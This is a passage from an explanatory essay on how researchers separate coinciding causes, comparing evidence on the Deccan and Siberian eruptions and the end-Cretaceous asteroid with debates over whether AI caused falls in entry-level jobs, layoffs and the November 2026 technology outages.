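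The surge came from a labelling error. Schoene, Eddy and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of Deccan Traps eruption rates using geochronologic data*, point out that the chart plotted each formation's total volume but labelled it as a rate. The later formations are larger, so their blocks were taller whether or not the lava erupted faster. Sprain has acknowledged the mistake. Her team's paper also gives actual rates, 0.4 ± 0.1 cubic kilometres a year before the boundary and 0.6 ± 0.2 after it. Applying the same rule to these rates gives a ratio of 0.9, which is too low to establish an increase.

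The 2021 paper then ran both sets of dates through the same statistical model. Schoene led one of the two original teams, so this was not a neutral review. The researchers simulated an eruption with four pulses and checked how precise the dates had to be to reveal the pulses. With errors of ±50,000 years, all four were visible. At ±150,000 it was hard to argue for more than two, and at ±200,000 the eruption looked constant. The real uranium–lead dates have an average error of ±64,000 years and the argon dates ±213,000. Sprain's argon dates therefore couldn't have shown the pulses even if the pulses were real, so they are not evidence against them.

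The two teams still disagree about where the impact falls in the lava pile. The uranium–lead dates place it near the top of the Poladpur lavas, while the argon dates suggest a lower position. The difference greatly affects how much of the harm can be attributed to the volcano. Sprain's team calculates that if the impact falls near the base of the Poladpur, about 75% of the lava erupted after it, and if it falls near the top, more than 50% did. Better dating may not settle the question soon. *Using Quantitative Paleosecular Variation Analysis to Refine the Tempo of Deccan Eruptions*, a 2025 conference abstract, notes that many of the best dates still overlap across hundreds of metres of lava.

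Both shares also rely on the same estimate of how much lava each formation once contained, so agreement between the two teams doesn't test that estimate. Much of the lava has eroded or lies under the sea, and volume estimates for provinces like this often differ by a factor of two to five, according to the 2021 paper.

Westerhold's team used sea-floor sediment instead of the lava pile. Slow changes in the direction of the Earth's axis leave a regular pattern in the sediment, with one cycle about every 20,400 years. The team counted these cycles down from the K–Pg boundary in cores from the Atlantic and Pacific. It found two shifts in the chemistry of osmium, a metal that fresh basalt can release into the sea as it weathers. The later shift lies about 14 cycles below the boundary. Because the boundary and the shifts are in the same cores, their order is certain, and miscounting one cycle would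 change the gap by only about 20,000 years.

The model from Westerhold's team needs between 560,000 and 840,000 cubic kilometres of basalt to produce the two shifts, but Sprain's team estimates that 124,000 cubic kilometres of lava erupted before the impact. The difference may be partly because Sprain's team sampled only the Western Ghats, while some of the earliest lava is on the less-studied Malwa Plateau. But Westerhold's team is also unsure how much osmium the basalt contained and allows that some may have reached the sea in other ways, so its dates are much stronger evidence than its volumes.

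Kale's team also gets its 70% from a wider area. *Reassessing the contribution of the Deccan Traps volcanism to the End Cretaceous Extinction* (2025), Sciency Thoughts' summary of the paper, explains that earlier geologists matched lavas across India by their chemistry and assigned many of them to the late Western Ghats formations. Kale's team redated much of this lava to before the boundary, largely because the sediments between the flows contain Cretaceous fossils. In the Western Ghats, the team places the Poladpur lavas just after the boundary, which is close to Sprain's preferred position.

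The fossils are good evidence that some of the old matches were wrong. They are weaker evidence that lava erupted in the last 300,000 years of the Cretaceous, because the period's final stage lasted about six million years. The magnetic reversals narrow the dates, but the 70% figure also depends on assumptions about lava that nobody can date properly. Two of these are that a quarter of the total lies offshore and that all of the offshore lava erupted after the impact.

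Kale's team rejects the zircon dates for the Poladpur because zircons survive great heat and volcanoes often rework them into later deposits. Schoene's team replies that its dates get younger up the lava pile, as they should, and that few of the crystals are much older than the eruptions. That is a reasonable defence, though two samples did not fit until the team moved the mapped top of the Poladpur down by about 100 metres at one site, which it says the chemistry of the lava allows.

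The evidence therefore supports a large Deccan phase before the impact but not any particular percentage. Even an exact percentage might not show when the eruptions did their harm. Sprain's team notes that the largest climate changes of the period came before the boundary, while the smallest lava formations were erupting, so either the volcanoes didn't cause those changes or much of the gas escaped before the lava did. Westerhold's team found that the deep sea warmed by 3–4°C after the eruptions of 66.28 million years ago and had slowly cooled to about its earlier temperature by just before the impact. If volcanic warming helped kill species at the boundary, it must have done so through lasting damage or a later pulse of warming.

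### An extinction with two dates

Geologists have dated the end-Permian extinction more directly, using ash beds among the fossils at Meishan, in China. Bowring, Shen and Burgess (2014), in *High-precision timeline for Earth's most severe extinction*, put its start at 251.941 ± 0.037 million years ago and its end at 251.880 ± 0.031 million. Subtracting these dates and combining their errors (√(37² + 31²) ≈ 48, in thousands of years) gives the length geologists often quote for the extinction, 61,000 ± 48,000 years.

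Burgess and Bowring then dated the Siberian Traps by the same method in *High-precision geochronology confirms voluminous magmatism before, during, and after Earth's most severe extinction* (2015). They concluded that about two-thirds of the lava erupted over roughly 300,000 years, before and during the extinction, and that the rest erupted over at least the next 500,000 years. According to Skeptical Science's *Earth's worst extinction "inescapably" tied to Siberian Traps, CO2, and climate change*, the dates for the lava and the extinction came from the same laboratories and tracers, so their shared errors largely cancel when the dates are compared.

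We can be confident that the Siberian Traps lava began erupting before the extinction started. Burgess, Muirhead and Bowring (2017), in *Initial pulse of Siberian Traps sills*, date the first lava to just before 252.24 ± 0.1 million years ago. That date is 299,000 years before the extinction began, and the gap is 2.8 times the combined error of 107,000 years.

In the same chronology, however, most of the lava had erupted before the extinction started, and the Meishan record shows little sign of disruption during that time. Burgess's team therefore blames a later stage, when magma began to spread underground in sheets called sills. The oldest dated sill is 251.907 ± 0.067 million years old, nominally 34,000 years younger than the start of the extinction. The combined error is 77,000 years, so the sills could still have come first, but the dates alone would not have identified them as the cause.

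The apparent delay between the eruptions and the extinction also depends on which losses one dates. *Age and pattern of the southern high-latitude continental end-Permian extinction constrained by multiproxy analysis* finds that forests in what is now Australia collapsed about 370,000 years before the losses at sea, at roughly the time the main Siberian lavas began to erupt. A researcher who looked only at the marine record at Meishan would miss this early collapse and conclude that the lava did little harm for 300,000 years.

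The Siberian and Deccan eruptions each lasted at least several hundred thousand years, so each was bound to overlap with almost anything that happened in that time. An overlap with a brief impact is more surprising, and therefore better evidence of a cause. Dates are also weak evidence that AI caused a harm, because AI has been present in some form throughout the years in question.

### When did the fall in entry-level jobs begin?

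Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, argue that job postings in AI-exposed occupations were falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, so higher rates fit the start of the decline better than AI does.

Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern in different records. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, they used monthly unemployment insurance data to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation, and found that the risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. They also used LinkedIn profiles to follow graduates into their first jobs. People who graduated from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates.

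The October 2026 version of the paper tests the two explanations together in a regression, which estimates how strongly an outcome is associated with each of several factors. The regression initially shows exposed occupations doing worse after ChatGPT's release, but this effect disappears when the researchers add interest rates.

That is a serious problem for anyone who treats November 2022 as the start of the harm. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because high interest rates and the period after ChatGPT's release cover nearly the same months. The Federal Reserve's rate was close to zero until March 2022, was almost 4% when ChatGPT was released, and stayed above 5% from May 2023 to September 2024. Between January 2021 and December 2024, the monthly rate correlates at about 0.94 with a marker that is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after.

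When two factors move together this closely, a regression can separate them only by using the few months in which they differ. Here those months are mainly spring to autumn 2022, when interest rates were rising and ChatGPT had not been released. If exposed occupations were already doing worse then, the regression will tend to attribute their later decline to interest rates too. It can't show whether a second cause took over in 2023 or 2024. The margin of error on the ChatGPT effect after interest rates are added also matters, because an effect can stop being statistically significant without being zero.

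A Swedish study uses the months when only one cause was present. Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates about seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't explain any decline during that gap. Later declines are harder to attribute, because higher rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on employment. Much of the harm from the 2022 rises would therefore have arrived after November, when AI was also a possible cause.

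*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, by the Stanford researchers who did the payroll study, answers the argument about dates by comparing exposed and less exposed young workers inside the same firm. A rise in borrowing costs affects the whole firm, so this comparison removes much of its effect. Some of the effect remains if a firm under pressure cuts its junior analysts before its junior warehouse staff. Measured this way, the decline becomes clear only in 2024.

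| Measure | When exposed occupations start to lose ground |
|---|---|
| Young workers' employment relative to less exposed jobs, in payroll data | Mid-2020, from a pandemic peak |
| Risk of unemployment | Early 2022 |
| Job postings | 2022, before ChatGPT |
| Young workers' employment, compared within the same firm | Clear only in 2024 |

These dates don't necessarily conflict. A firm that stops advertising junior posts in May may not have noticeably fewer juniors until the following year, because most of those it already employs stay on. Job postings and payrolls are rather like the uranium and argon clocks. Each may be consistent with itself, but comparing them requires knowing the offset between them, which more data from either one alone won't reveal.

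A decline also starts some time before it is clear in the data. If the gap between two groups grows by half a percentage point a month and the margin of error is five points, the gap will take ten months to stand out. At that rate, a within-firm decline that became clear in early 2024 could have begun in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, or earlier if it grew more slowly at first.

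The 2024 date suggests that the decline inside firms is at least partly separate from the slump in job postings that began in 2022, so the early start of that slump doesn't rule AI out as a cause. But the date also means that the Stanford team's best evidence for AI's role hardly applies to 2022 and 2023, when much of the wider slowdown took place.

### A cause that grew, and employers who looked ahead

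November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, is a convenient but misleading date for AI's arrival. Some programmers were using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, before then. Much stronger models followed from 2023, and firms adopted them at different speeds, so any effect on jobs probably built up gradually.

If AI's effect may begin at any point between late 2022 and 2026, AI is harder to rule out as a cause, but a match in timing is also less persuasive, because almost any decline in those years will fit. The case for AI as the cause would be stronger if its supporters predicted how long employers take to respond to a new model, and then found that same delay after each major release.

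Expectations complicate the dates further. An employer who thinks that AI will soon do junior work may stop hiring juniors before the software is good enough. The harm would then come before the capability, and a strict test of timing would wrongly rule out AI as a cause. It may be more accurate to blame the employer's *belief* about AI. This matters because hiring is more likely to recover if the belief turns out to be wrong than if the software really can do the work.

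Employers and investors also anticipated the other causes. Market interest rates began to climb in late 2021, when investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates, so some firms faced higher borrowing costs before March 2022. Congress passed the change to Section 174 in 2017, more than four years before it took effect, although many firms expected lawmakers to cancel it. A policy's effects can therefore begin before its official start date.

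Few employers could have been cutting junior posts in early 2022 because they foresaw ChatGPT, so the decline that Frank's team found at that time almost certainly began for another reason. But timing can't show how much each cause contributed to the losses in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, because every suspected cause was present by then.

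## Looking for traces that only one cause leaves

When dates can't separate coincident causes, researchers can look for traces, which are physical or documentary evidence that a particular cause was present. The most useful traces are those that only one of the suspected causes leaves.

### Putting a number on a trace

A trace is diagnostic if it is likely when the cause acted and unlikely when it didn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

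likelihood ratio = chance of finding the trace if the cause acted / chance of finding it if the cause did not act

The new odds of the cause are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 20% chance that an asteroid hit the Earth at the time of some extinction, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then looks for shocked quartz, a mineral with a distinctive pattern of fractures. In this example, geologists would find it after 60% of large impacts and in only 0.5% of cases without one (both figures are invented), so the ratio is 0.6/0.005, or 120. If she finds the quartz, the odds rise to 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

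If she finds no shocked quartz, the ratio is 0.4/0.995, or about 0.4, and the probability falls only from 20% to 9%. Its absence is weak evidence because four in ten impacts would leave no shocked quartz that anyone could find.

Laboratory errors matter more than they may seem to. If the test also gave a positive result in one in 20 cases where there was no shocked quartz, the ratio for a positive result would fall from 120 to about 11, and the probability from 97% to 74%. Repeating the test helps only if the second test could avoid the error in the first, so two laboratories that test halves of the same contaminated sample provide little more evidence than one.

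### Traces of the asteroid

| Trace | What can produce it | What it excludes as the source |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium in boundary clay worldwide | An asteroid, or possibly eruptions from deep in the Earth | Disease or a change in sea level |
| Shocked quartz | An asteroid or a nuclear explosion | Volcanism |
| Glass spherules | An asteroid, though eruptions make similar beads | Slow changes in climate or sea level |
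| Ruthenium isotopes of an asteroid type | An asteroid of that type | Volcanism and other types of asteroid |
| Mercury | Eruptions, wildfires or eroded soil | Very little by itself |
| A fall in osmium-187 relative to osmium-188 | Fresh basalt or an asteroid | Erosion of old continental rock |

Cleland (2011) explains in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that the iridium the Alvarez group found in 1980 eliminated most of the proposed causes of the extinction, but at first left volcanism as well as an asteroid impact. Eruptions can bring up material from the Earth's mantle, which holds more iridium than the crust. Later fieldwork undermined the idea that volcanoes could have spread so much iridium around the world.

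Shocked quartz was more decisive evidence. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported quartz grains from the boundary with crossing sets of parallel fractures. Quartz fractures this way only under enormous pressure, and at the time geologists knew of such grains only from meteor craters and nuclear test sites. Some researchers suggested that violent eruptions could also make them, but fieldwork did not support this.

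Spherules are glass beads that form when an impact melts rock and sprays it into the air. Volcanoes also make glass beads, so geologists check the chemistry. Impact glass contains very little water, and its composition can match the rock that the asteroid hit. Geologists can also check the boundary clay's ruthenium isotopes, which are versions of the element with different masses. In 2024 Mario Fischer-Gödde's team at the University of Cologne found that the clay's mix of these isotopes matches that of carbonaceous asteroids from the outer solar system and differs from that of Earth's rocks.

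These traces rule out volcanism only as the source of the boundary layer. They can't show that the Deccan volcanoes were inactive at the time or did no harm. When two causes coincide, strong evidence for one doesn't necessarily count against the other.

### Traces of the eruptions

The lava from the Deccan eruptions is still there, so geologists don't need chemical traces to know that the eruptions happened. They look for traces in sea-floor sediment to learn when the eruptions were most active and how far their products spread.

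Erupting volcanoes release mercury as a gas, which can travel around the world before it settles, so a mercury-rich layer could mark an eruption thousands of kilometres away. Sinnesael, Percival and colleagues (2024), in *Deep marine records of Deccan Trap volcanism*, tested this by placing mercury and osmium records from many sites on a common timeline. The osmium signal was clearly reproducible worldwide. The mercury records formed no consistent pattern, and the deep-sea sites showed no clear changes in mercury in the last part of the Cretaceous. The eruptions certainly took place, so mercury did poorly as a marker. A lack of mercury at another extinction would therefore not be good evidence that no volcano had erupted.

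Osmium is ambiguous in a different way, because fresh basalt and asteroids both contain little osmium-187 relative to osmium-188, and either can lower that ratio in seawater. Geologists can usually tell the two apart by where the drop appears in the sediment, since the asteroid's osmium arrived all at once at the boundary. But some of the asteroid's metals later moved through the sediment. Sinnesael and colleagues re-examined how far the metals had moved and could not exclude a small drop in the ratio from a pulse of eruptions about 50,000 years before the impact.

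Mercury is also doubtful as a time marker for the end-Permian extinction. Researchers have used mercury spikes in South China to mark when the extinction happened, assuming the spikes are all the same age. Paul, Ramezani and Schaltegger (2023), in *Extending the geochronological record of intrusive rocks of the Siberian Traps*, dated underground sheets of magma from a part of Siberia that had no high-precision dates. Their preliminary dates run from 251.5 to 250.0 million years ago, well after the extinction. If those intrusions also released mercury, some spikes could be hundreds of thousands of years too young to mark the extinction. The dates come from baddeleyite, a mineral that may lose lead and so appear younger than it is, and the team planned to check them against zircon.

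### The end-Permian impact that nobody could confirm

The success of the asteroid hypothesis for the end-Cretaceous extinction led researchers to look for an impact at the end of the Permian too. *Articles*, Smith's round-up of research for The Scientist, describes an early search, a 1988 study by Zhou and Kyte of three sections of Chinese rock that span the boundary. Zhou and Kyte found no extra iridium, and other elements pointed to intense volcanism.

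In 2001 Luann Becker and colleagues reported a different trace in *Impact Event at the Permian-Triassic Boundary*. They said that sediment from the boundary contained fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and that these held helium and argon with isotope ratios like those in some primitive meteorites. Becker told Science News, in *Extinctions Tied to Impact from Space*, that there was "no question" the finding pointed to an impactor. The geochemist Kenneth Farley, who was not on the team, called it the first really strong evidence that an impact had accompanied the extinction.

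Farley, Ward and colleagues (2005), in *Absence of Extraterrestrial 3He in Permian–Triassic Age Sedimentary Rocks*, then tested samples from Opal Creek in Canada and found no helium-3 from space. They also heated sediments and found that this helium escapes quickly above about 70°C, a temperature that rocks of this age have probably reached during burial. Its absence at Opal Creek is therefore very weak evidence against an impact, because any helium an impact left would probably have escaped.

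The heating experiments cast much more doubt on the positive results. Some of the reported helium came from Graphite Peak in Antarctica, where the rocks had been so hot that Farley and colleagues call the helium's survival "inexplicable". They suggest that the samples had recently been contaminated.

Other researchers, using a newer method, also found no fullerenes in samples from the end-Permian and end-Cretaceous boundaries, according to NASA's *Rethinking a geologic indicator for impact events*. Fullerenes may sometimes form during extraction from the rock. These doubts also weaken the end-Cretaceous case slightly, since Cleland lists fullerenes among the later evidence for that impact, but the case rests mainly on iridium and shocked quartz from around the world.

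In 2004 Becker, Poreda and colleagues argued in *Bedout* that the Bedout High, a buried rise in the rock off north-western Australia, was the centre of an impact crater. They cited seismic and gravity surveys, and drill cores containing what they identified as melted rock, silica glass and shocked minerals.

*Is Bedout an Impact Crater?* rejected nearly all of this. It argued that the surveys showed a rise that wasn't circular and no crater, that the cores looked like broken volcanic rock, and that Becker's team had not shown that the supposed shocked glass was glass at all. Andrew Glikson, another critic, listed traces that a true impact structure should contain, including shocked quartz and metals from the asteroid. In *Response to Comment on "Bedout"*, Becker's team replied that Glikson had ignored the team's own criterion, shocked glass, which forms at such high pressures that shocked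 quartz need not be there.

The shape of the structure was easier to check. *Geophysical evaluation of the proposed Bedout impact structure, northwest shelf of Australia* (Mueller, 2005) reports two separate highs with a fault zone between them and no ring-shaped basin around them. A straight basin at least 400 kilometres long lay on one side. All this fits crust that had stretched and pulled apart. The blog post *New paper on Bedout High Australia* (2006) quotes the final version of the study, which concludes that the data "fail nearly all unequivocal criteria for impact crater recognition".

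No one has independently confirmed an end-Permian impact. One could still have happened, because almost all of the sea floor from that time has since sunk into the mantle, along with any craters in it. The dispute over shocked glass would be easier to avoid now. *Impact-diagnostic criteria for use in confirming a meteorite impact origin* (Cavosie, Alwmark and colleagues, 2026) sets out recommended criteria for the Meteoritical Society, which has a committee to judge new candidates. Agreeing on the criteria in advance makes it harder for a team to choose the ones its own site happens to meet.

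### Smoking guns and lost evidence

Carol Cleland, a philosopher of science, based an account of historical research partly on the end-Cretaceous extinction. Cleland says that geologists propose several explanations for the traces they have, then search for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others.

Cleland (2001) argues in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* that looking for distinctive traces works because events leave far more evidence than anyone needs to infer them. A volcano scatters ash, pumice, lava and gas, and a small sample is enough to show that it erupted. Similarly, a burglar who wipes away a fingerprint may still leave a footprint. Predicting an eruption is much harder because so many conditions have to be right.

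Derek Turner accepts that much research works this way but denies that all of it does. In *Historical geology* (2013), he gives the example of the "Lilliput effect", the tendency of animals to be smaller after a mass extinction. It is a pattern across a vast number of fossils, so no single fossil could prove it or reveal its cause. Similarly, the 19% shortfall in entry-level jobs is a pattern in millions of payroll records, and we shouldn't expect one worker's file to explain it.

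Turner has also argued that natural processes permanently destroy some evidence, so some questions about the past can never be answered. That may well be true, but it is hard to know which questions they are. Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as an example, but a few years later researchers began to work out some of those colours from microscopic pigment structures in fossil feathers. Cleland grants that researchers may not find a smoking gun even where one exists.

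Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, thinks this debate focuses too much on the evidence that time destroys. How people produce, store and manage data also affects what researchers can learn. This matters especially for AI, because a company can quickly delete the only record of what its software did.

### From presence to effect

Even a perfect trace shows only that a cause was present. It doesn't show that the cause had an effect.

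By the late 1980s, iridium and shocked quartz had convinced most geologists that an asteroid had hit the Earth. According to Cleland, many palaeontologists still doubted that it had caused the extinction. They were right to ask for more evidence, because fossil dating at the time could not distinguish a collapse within a few years from one spread over 10,000 years or more, so researchers had to study the fossils themselves. Peter Ward showed that ammonites continued right up to the boundary. Botanists found abundant pollen from flowering plants just below it and fern spores just above. Ferns are among the first plants to return to devastated ground.

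Inferring harm from a volcanic trace can be misleading. Sinnesael and colleagues used osmium to estimate how much Deccan basalt was weathering late in the Cretaceous. Weathering basalt removes carbon dioxide from the air, and they concluded that it probably removed more than the eruptions were adding. A strong trace of the eruptions may therefore date from a time when their net effect was to cool a warm climate.

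### Records of AI at work

The traces of AI in a workplace are mostly documents. A software licence shows that a firm paid for an AI system, usage records show whether employees opened it, and system logs can show which tasks it did and when. Logs are the most diagnostic because they would record an AI system answering the routine customer queries that trainees used to handle, whereas the licence would look the same if nobody had used the software. But none of these records shows whether the firm would otherwise have hired another trainee.

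Frank and colleagues cite Danish research on workplaces that support the use of chatbots, where nearly all workers used them with no measurable effect on earnings. This is good evidence against treating widespread use as proof of harm, but weaker evidence that beginners are safe, because the earnings of people who already have jobs could hold steady while firms hire fewer newcomers.

Employers' explanations for layoffs seem to provide a direct statement of cause, which the logs can't. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts these explanations every month. The table combines the firm's totals for announced job cuts, from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with the number employers linked to AI, from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

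| Period | Announced US job cuts | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown seventeenfold between October and November. Much of the jump may come from one company. In November Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, announced plans to cut between a fifth and three-tenths of its product-supply jobs by 2030, and gave AI as one of the reasons. Employers in Ohio announced 15,790 job cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger counted the whole plan under AI, the November figure includes jobs that will exist for years and cuts that also had other causes.

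Human Resources Director points out that Challenger counts the reasons employers give for layoffs without verifying them. Employers have a motive to choose flattering reasons, because automation may sound better to investors than weak sales. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs caused by poor results or earlier overhiring.

Their support for this is mostly indirect. They cite studies that found little effect of AI on wages or working hours. These findings make it doubtful that AI caused so many layoffs, but they can't show that a particular company gave a false reason. To test one company's claim, an investigator would want to know whether its AI system was already doing the work when the company announced the cuts.

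Disclosure rules might produce better evidence, but they also change employers' motives. Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting large layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if automation was a reason, with a follow-up question about AI. Almost no employers ticked it in the first year. Employers may have been more careful on an official form than in a press release, or may have wanted to avoid attention from the state.

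Even if firms explained their layoffs honestly, their answers would miss most of the harm in the jobs case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a run of technology failures made AI an obvious suspect. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on the 16th, and on the 17th Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The next day The Week published *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), whose headline already named AI as a common cause.

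*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no sign of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack behind them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that AI was not the source. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. These are the companies' own explanations, and outsiders can't check them against the logs. Still, separate faults in separate systems are what we would expect if the outages coincided by chance.

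AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after being patched and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency's logs could confirm which patch brought the network down. But AI's part in the outage depends on whether people would have found the same flaws that autumn without AI, and the logs couldn't show that.

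## Working out how each cause does harm and whom it hits

To show that a cause did the harm and was not merely present, researchers need a mechanism, a chain of steps leading from the cause to the deaths or lost jobs. They also need to show that the dose, the amount of the harmful part that reached the victims, was large enough. A cause's total size can be a poor guide to its dose. A barrel of weedkiller in a shed, for example, does less damage than a cupful on the leaves.

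Researchers can then test the mechanism against selectivity, the pattern of who suffered and who escaped. Poison in a well kills the people who drank from it, and poison gas kills the people downwind, so a list of the dead can help researchers tell the two apart.

### The deadly part of the Siberian Traps

If the sheer volume of lava had caused the end-Permian extinction, most species should have died while most of the lava was erupting. Burgess and colleagues divide the Siberian eruptions into three stages, and the extinction falls at the start of the second.

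| Stage | Began (million years ago) | What the magma did | What happened in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just before 252.24 | About two-thirds of the lava erupted, more than a million cubic kilometres | Little sign of disruption |
| 2 | 251.907 | Lava stopped, and magma spread underground in sills | Mass extinction and an abrupt change in the ocean's carbon |
| 3 | 251.483 | Lava returned while sills kept forming | Carbon began to return towards its earlier state |

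In the first stage, the magma probably rose quickly through a narrow set of near-vertical channels, so it heated little of the rock around it. The lava then piled up on the surface, and its weight may have squeezed the crust enough to stop more magma from rising. The magma pushed sideways instead, into the sediments of the Tunguska basin, some of which were rich in oil and gas. The resulting sills cover more than 1.5 million square kilometres, and their heat would have released huge amounts of carbon dioxide and methane.

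Sills kept forming for about 500,000 years, far longer than the extinction lasted, so most came too late to have triggered it. Burgess and colleagues therefore blame only the first sills, which spread through rock that still held all its gas. Later sills entered rock that had already lost much of it.

This explains why a million cubic kilometres of lava could do so little damage while a smaller amount of magma could do so much. But the argument is partly by elimination. The team did not measure how much gas the first sills released, and the dates are uncertain enough that those sills may have formed slightly after the extinction began. The early collapse of forests in what is now Australia also suggests that the lava did some harm on land.

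Burgess and colleagues extend the idea to other eruptions. Three of the flood basalt provinces linked to large extinctions in the past 300 million years had widespread sills in sedimentary basins. The Deccan Traps did not, so the team infers that the Deccan eruptions played a limited part in the end-Cretaceous extinction, although it allows that they may have contributed along with the asteroid. This inference relies on a pattern found in only three provinces.

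### Sulphur and carbon dioxide from the Deccan Traps

The Deccan eruptions released sulphur dioxide, which cools the climate, and carbon dioxide, which warms it. Acid rain removes the sulphur within about 50 years, so the cooling depends on how fast the lava erupts. The same volume of lava could cause a severe cold spell if it erupted in a century and almost no cooling if it erupted over 100,000 years. Carbon dioxide can build up from one eruption to the next. It also escapes from magma that never reaches the surface, so the volume of lava is a poor measure of how much carbon dioxide was released.

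O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues (2024), in *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event*, looked for the effects of both gases in ancient peat. Bacteria in peat adjust the fats in their membranes to the temperature, and those fats can survive for tens of millions of years. The team measured them in peats from two sites 750 kilometres apart, in North Dakota and Colorado.

The air warmed by about 3°C over the last 100,000 years of the Cretaceous, which the team attributes to carbon dioxide from the Deccan. About 30,000 years before the K–Pg boundary, the temperature fell by about 2°C at one site and 5°C at the other. Uranium–lead dates put the peak of the eruptions at the same time, so sulphur is the likely cause. The cold lasted no more than 10,000 years in the record. It was probably briefer and more severe than the record shows, because growing roots mix younger peat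 with older peat and blur the signal. The warmth had returned before the extinction.

Of 17 kinds of flowering plant present in North Dakota before the cold, 15 survived at least until the boundary. This is good evidence that this burst of sulphur did not cause the extinction of plants in the region, although it comes from only 12 samples. The temperatures are uncertain because converting the fats to degrees has an error of ±4.7°C, which is larger than most of the changes. The main reason to trust the record is that both sites cooled and recovered together.

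The peats are weaker evidence about carbon dioxide, because the air was still warm when the asteroid hit. The plants had survived that warming too, but other species may have been more sensitive to it. The warming may also have been regional, since the deep-sea record from Westerhold's team shows slow cooling leading up to the impact.

### Heat, darkness and cold from the asteroid

The asteroid could have killed in several ways, beginning within hours. The impact vaporised rock, some of which condensed into glass spherules that heated up as they fell back through the air. Earlier calculations suggested that this heat could kill exposed animals but probably could not start many forest fires.

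A study by Brandon Johnson and colleagues, published in July 2026, adds the effect of fine dust. AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs' world on fire* (2026) explains that a worldwide layer of dust would have stopped the heat from escaping into space and sent it back down. The calculated surface heat is 3.5 times greater than from the spherules alone. In Purdue University's *Dinosaur-killing asteroid also created a dust cloud that insulated Earth*, Johnson puts the dose at 17 times what would kill any human, enough to ignite grass and pine needles. Animals in burrows or under water could have survived.

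Johnson thinks the heat killed more than the winter that followed. The dose of heat depends on how evenly the dust spread around the world, and the best evidence of fires comes from North America, fairly close to the crater. Chiarenza, who did not work on the study, told AGU that a record of fully global fires may still be found but that "we just don't have it so far".

After the fires, particles high in the atmosphere blocked sunlight for years, but researchers disagree about which particles mattered most. According to Lopatka, in *The dust that may have killed the dinosaurs*, a 2023 study pointed to dust, whereas some earlier studies had found that soot blocked more light. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* argues that the soot that cooled the planet came from burning rock at the impact site, because soot from wildfires would not have risen high enough. In that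 case, the dose would have depended on the local rock, as in Siberia, and the same asteroid might have done much less harm if it had landed elsewhere.

Sulphur is the third candidate, and its estimated dose has recently fallen. The figure of 325 billion tonnes that Hull and colleagues use comes from a computer simulation of the impact. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction associated with the Chicxulub impact event* (Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on measurements of the sulphur that fell back to Earth. Sulphur from the rocks under the crater has a distinctive mix of isotopes, so the team could estimate how much of it had settled at the boundary in five places on land. Assuming it fell evenly over the planet, they calculated a total of 67 ± 39 billion tonnes, about a fifth of the simulated amount.

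The five sites gave similar totals, between 48 and 104 billion tonnes, which makes it less likely that local conditions distorted the result. But all five are in North America. The ±39 reflects the spread among them, so it doesn't account for errors they share, such as the one that would result if fallout was heavier or lighter elsewhere.

With a fifth of the sulphur, the cooling could still be more than a fifth as strong. Rodiouchkina and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which the cooling levelled off above about 30 billion tonnes of sulphur, and most of the range they estimate lies above that level. They expect a milder winter than recent simulations produced, but they did not run a new simulation to find out how much milder.

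Rodiouchkina goes further in Luleå University of Technology's *Sulphur less crucial to the demise of the dinosaurs* (2025), saying that the result points to a lack of light rather than to cold. In University of St Andrews' *A sulphurous death for unlucky dinosaurs*, Christopher Junium argues instead that dust, soot and fire did the first damage, but that sulphur prolonged the cold and the length of the cold made the extinction so severe. His argument is harder to defend if the new estimate is right.

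The dispute matters less when choosing between the asteroid and the volcanoes, because the impact produced the dust, the soot and this sulphur. It would matter more if all three doses were too small, since the eruptions would then have to account for more of the extinction.

### Which sea creatures died

Each of these mechanisms should have harmed some forms of life more than others.

| Mechanism | Who should suffer most | Who should escape |
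|---|---|---|
| Intense heat | Land animals in the open | Animals in burrows or under water |
| Long darkness | Plants, plankton that need light, and everything that eats them | Animals that can live on dead matter |
| Cold | Species used to steady warmth | Species used to cold |
| Acid surface water | Shell-builders near the surface | Life on the deep-sea floor |

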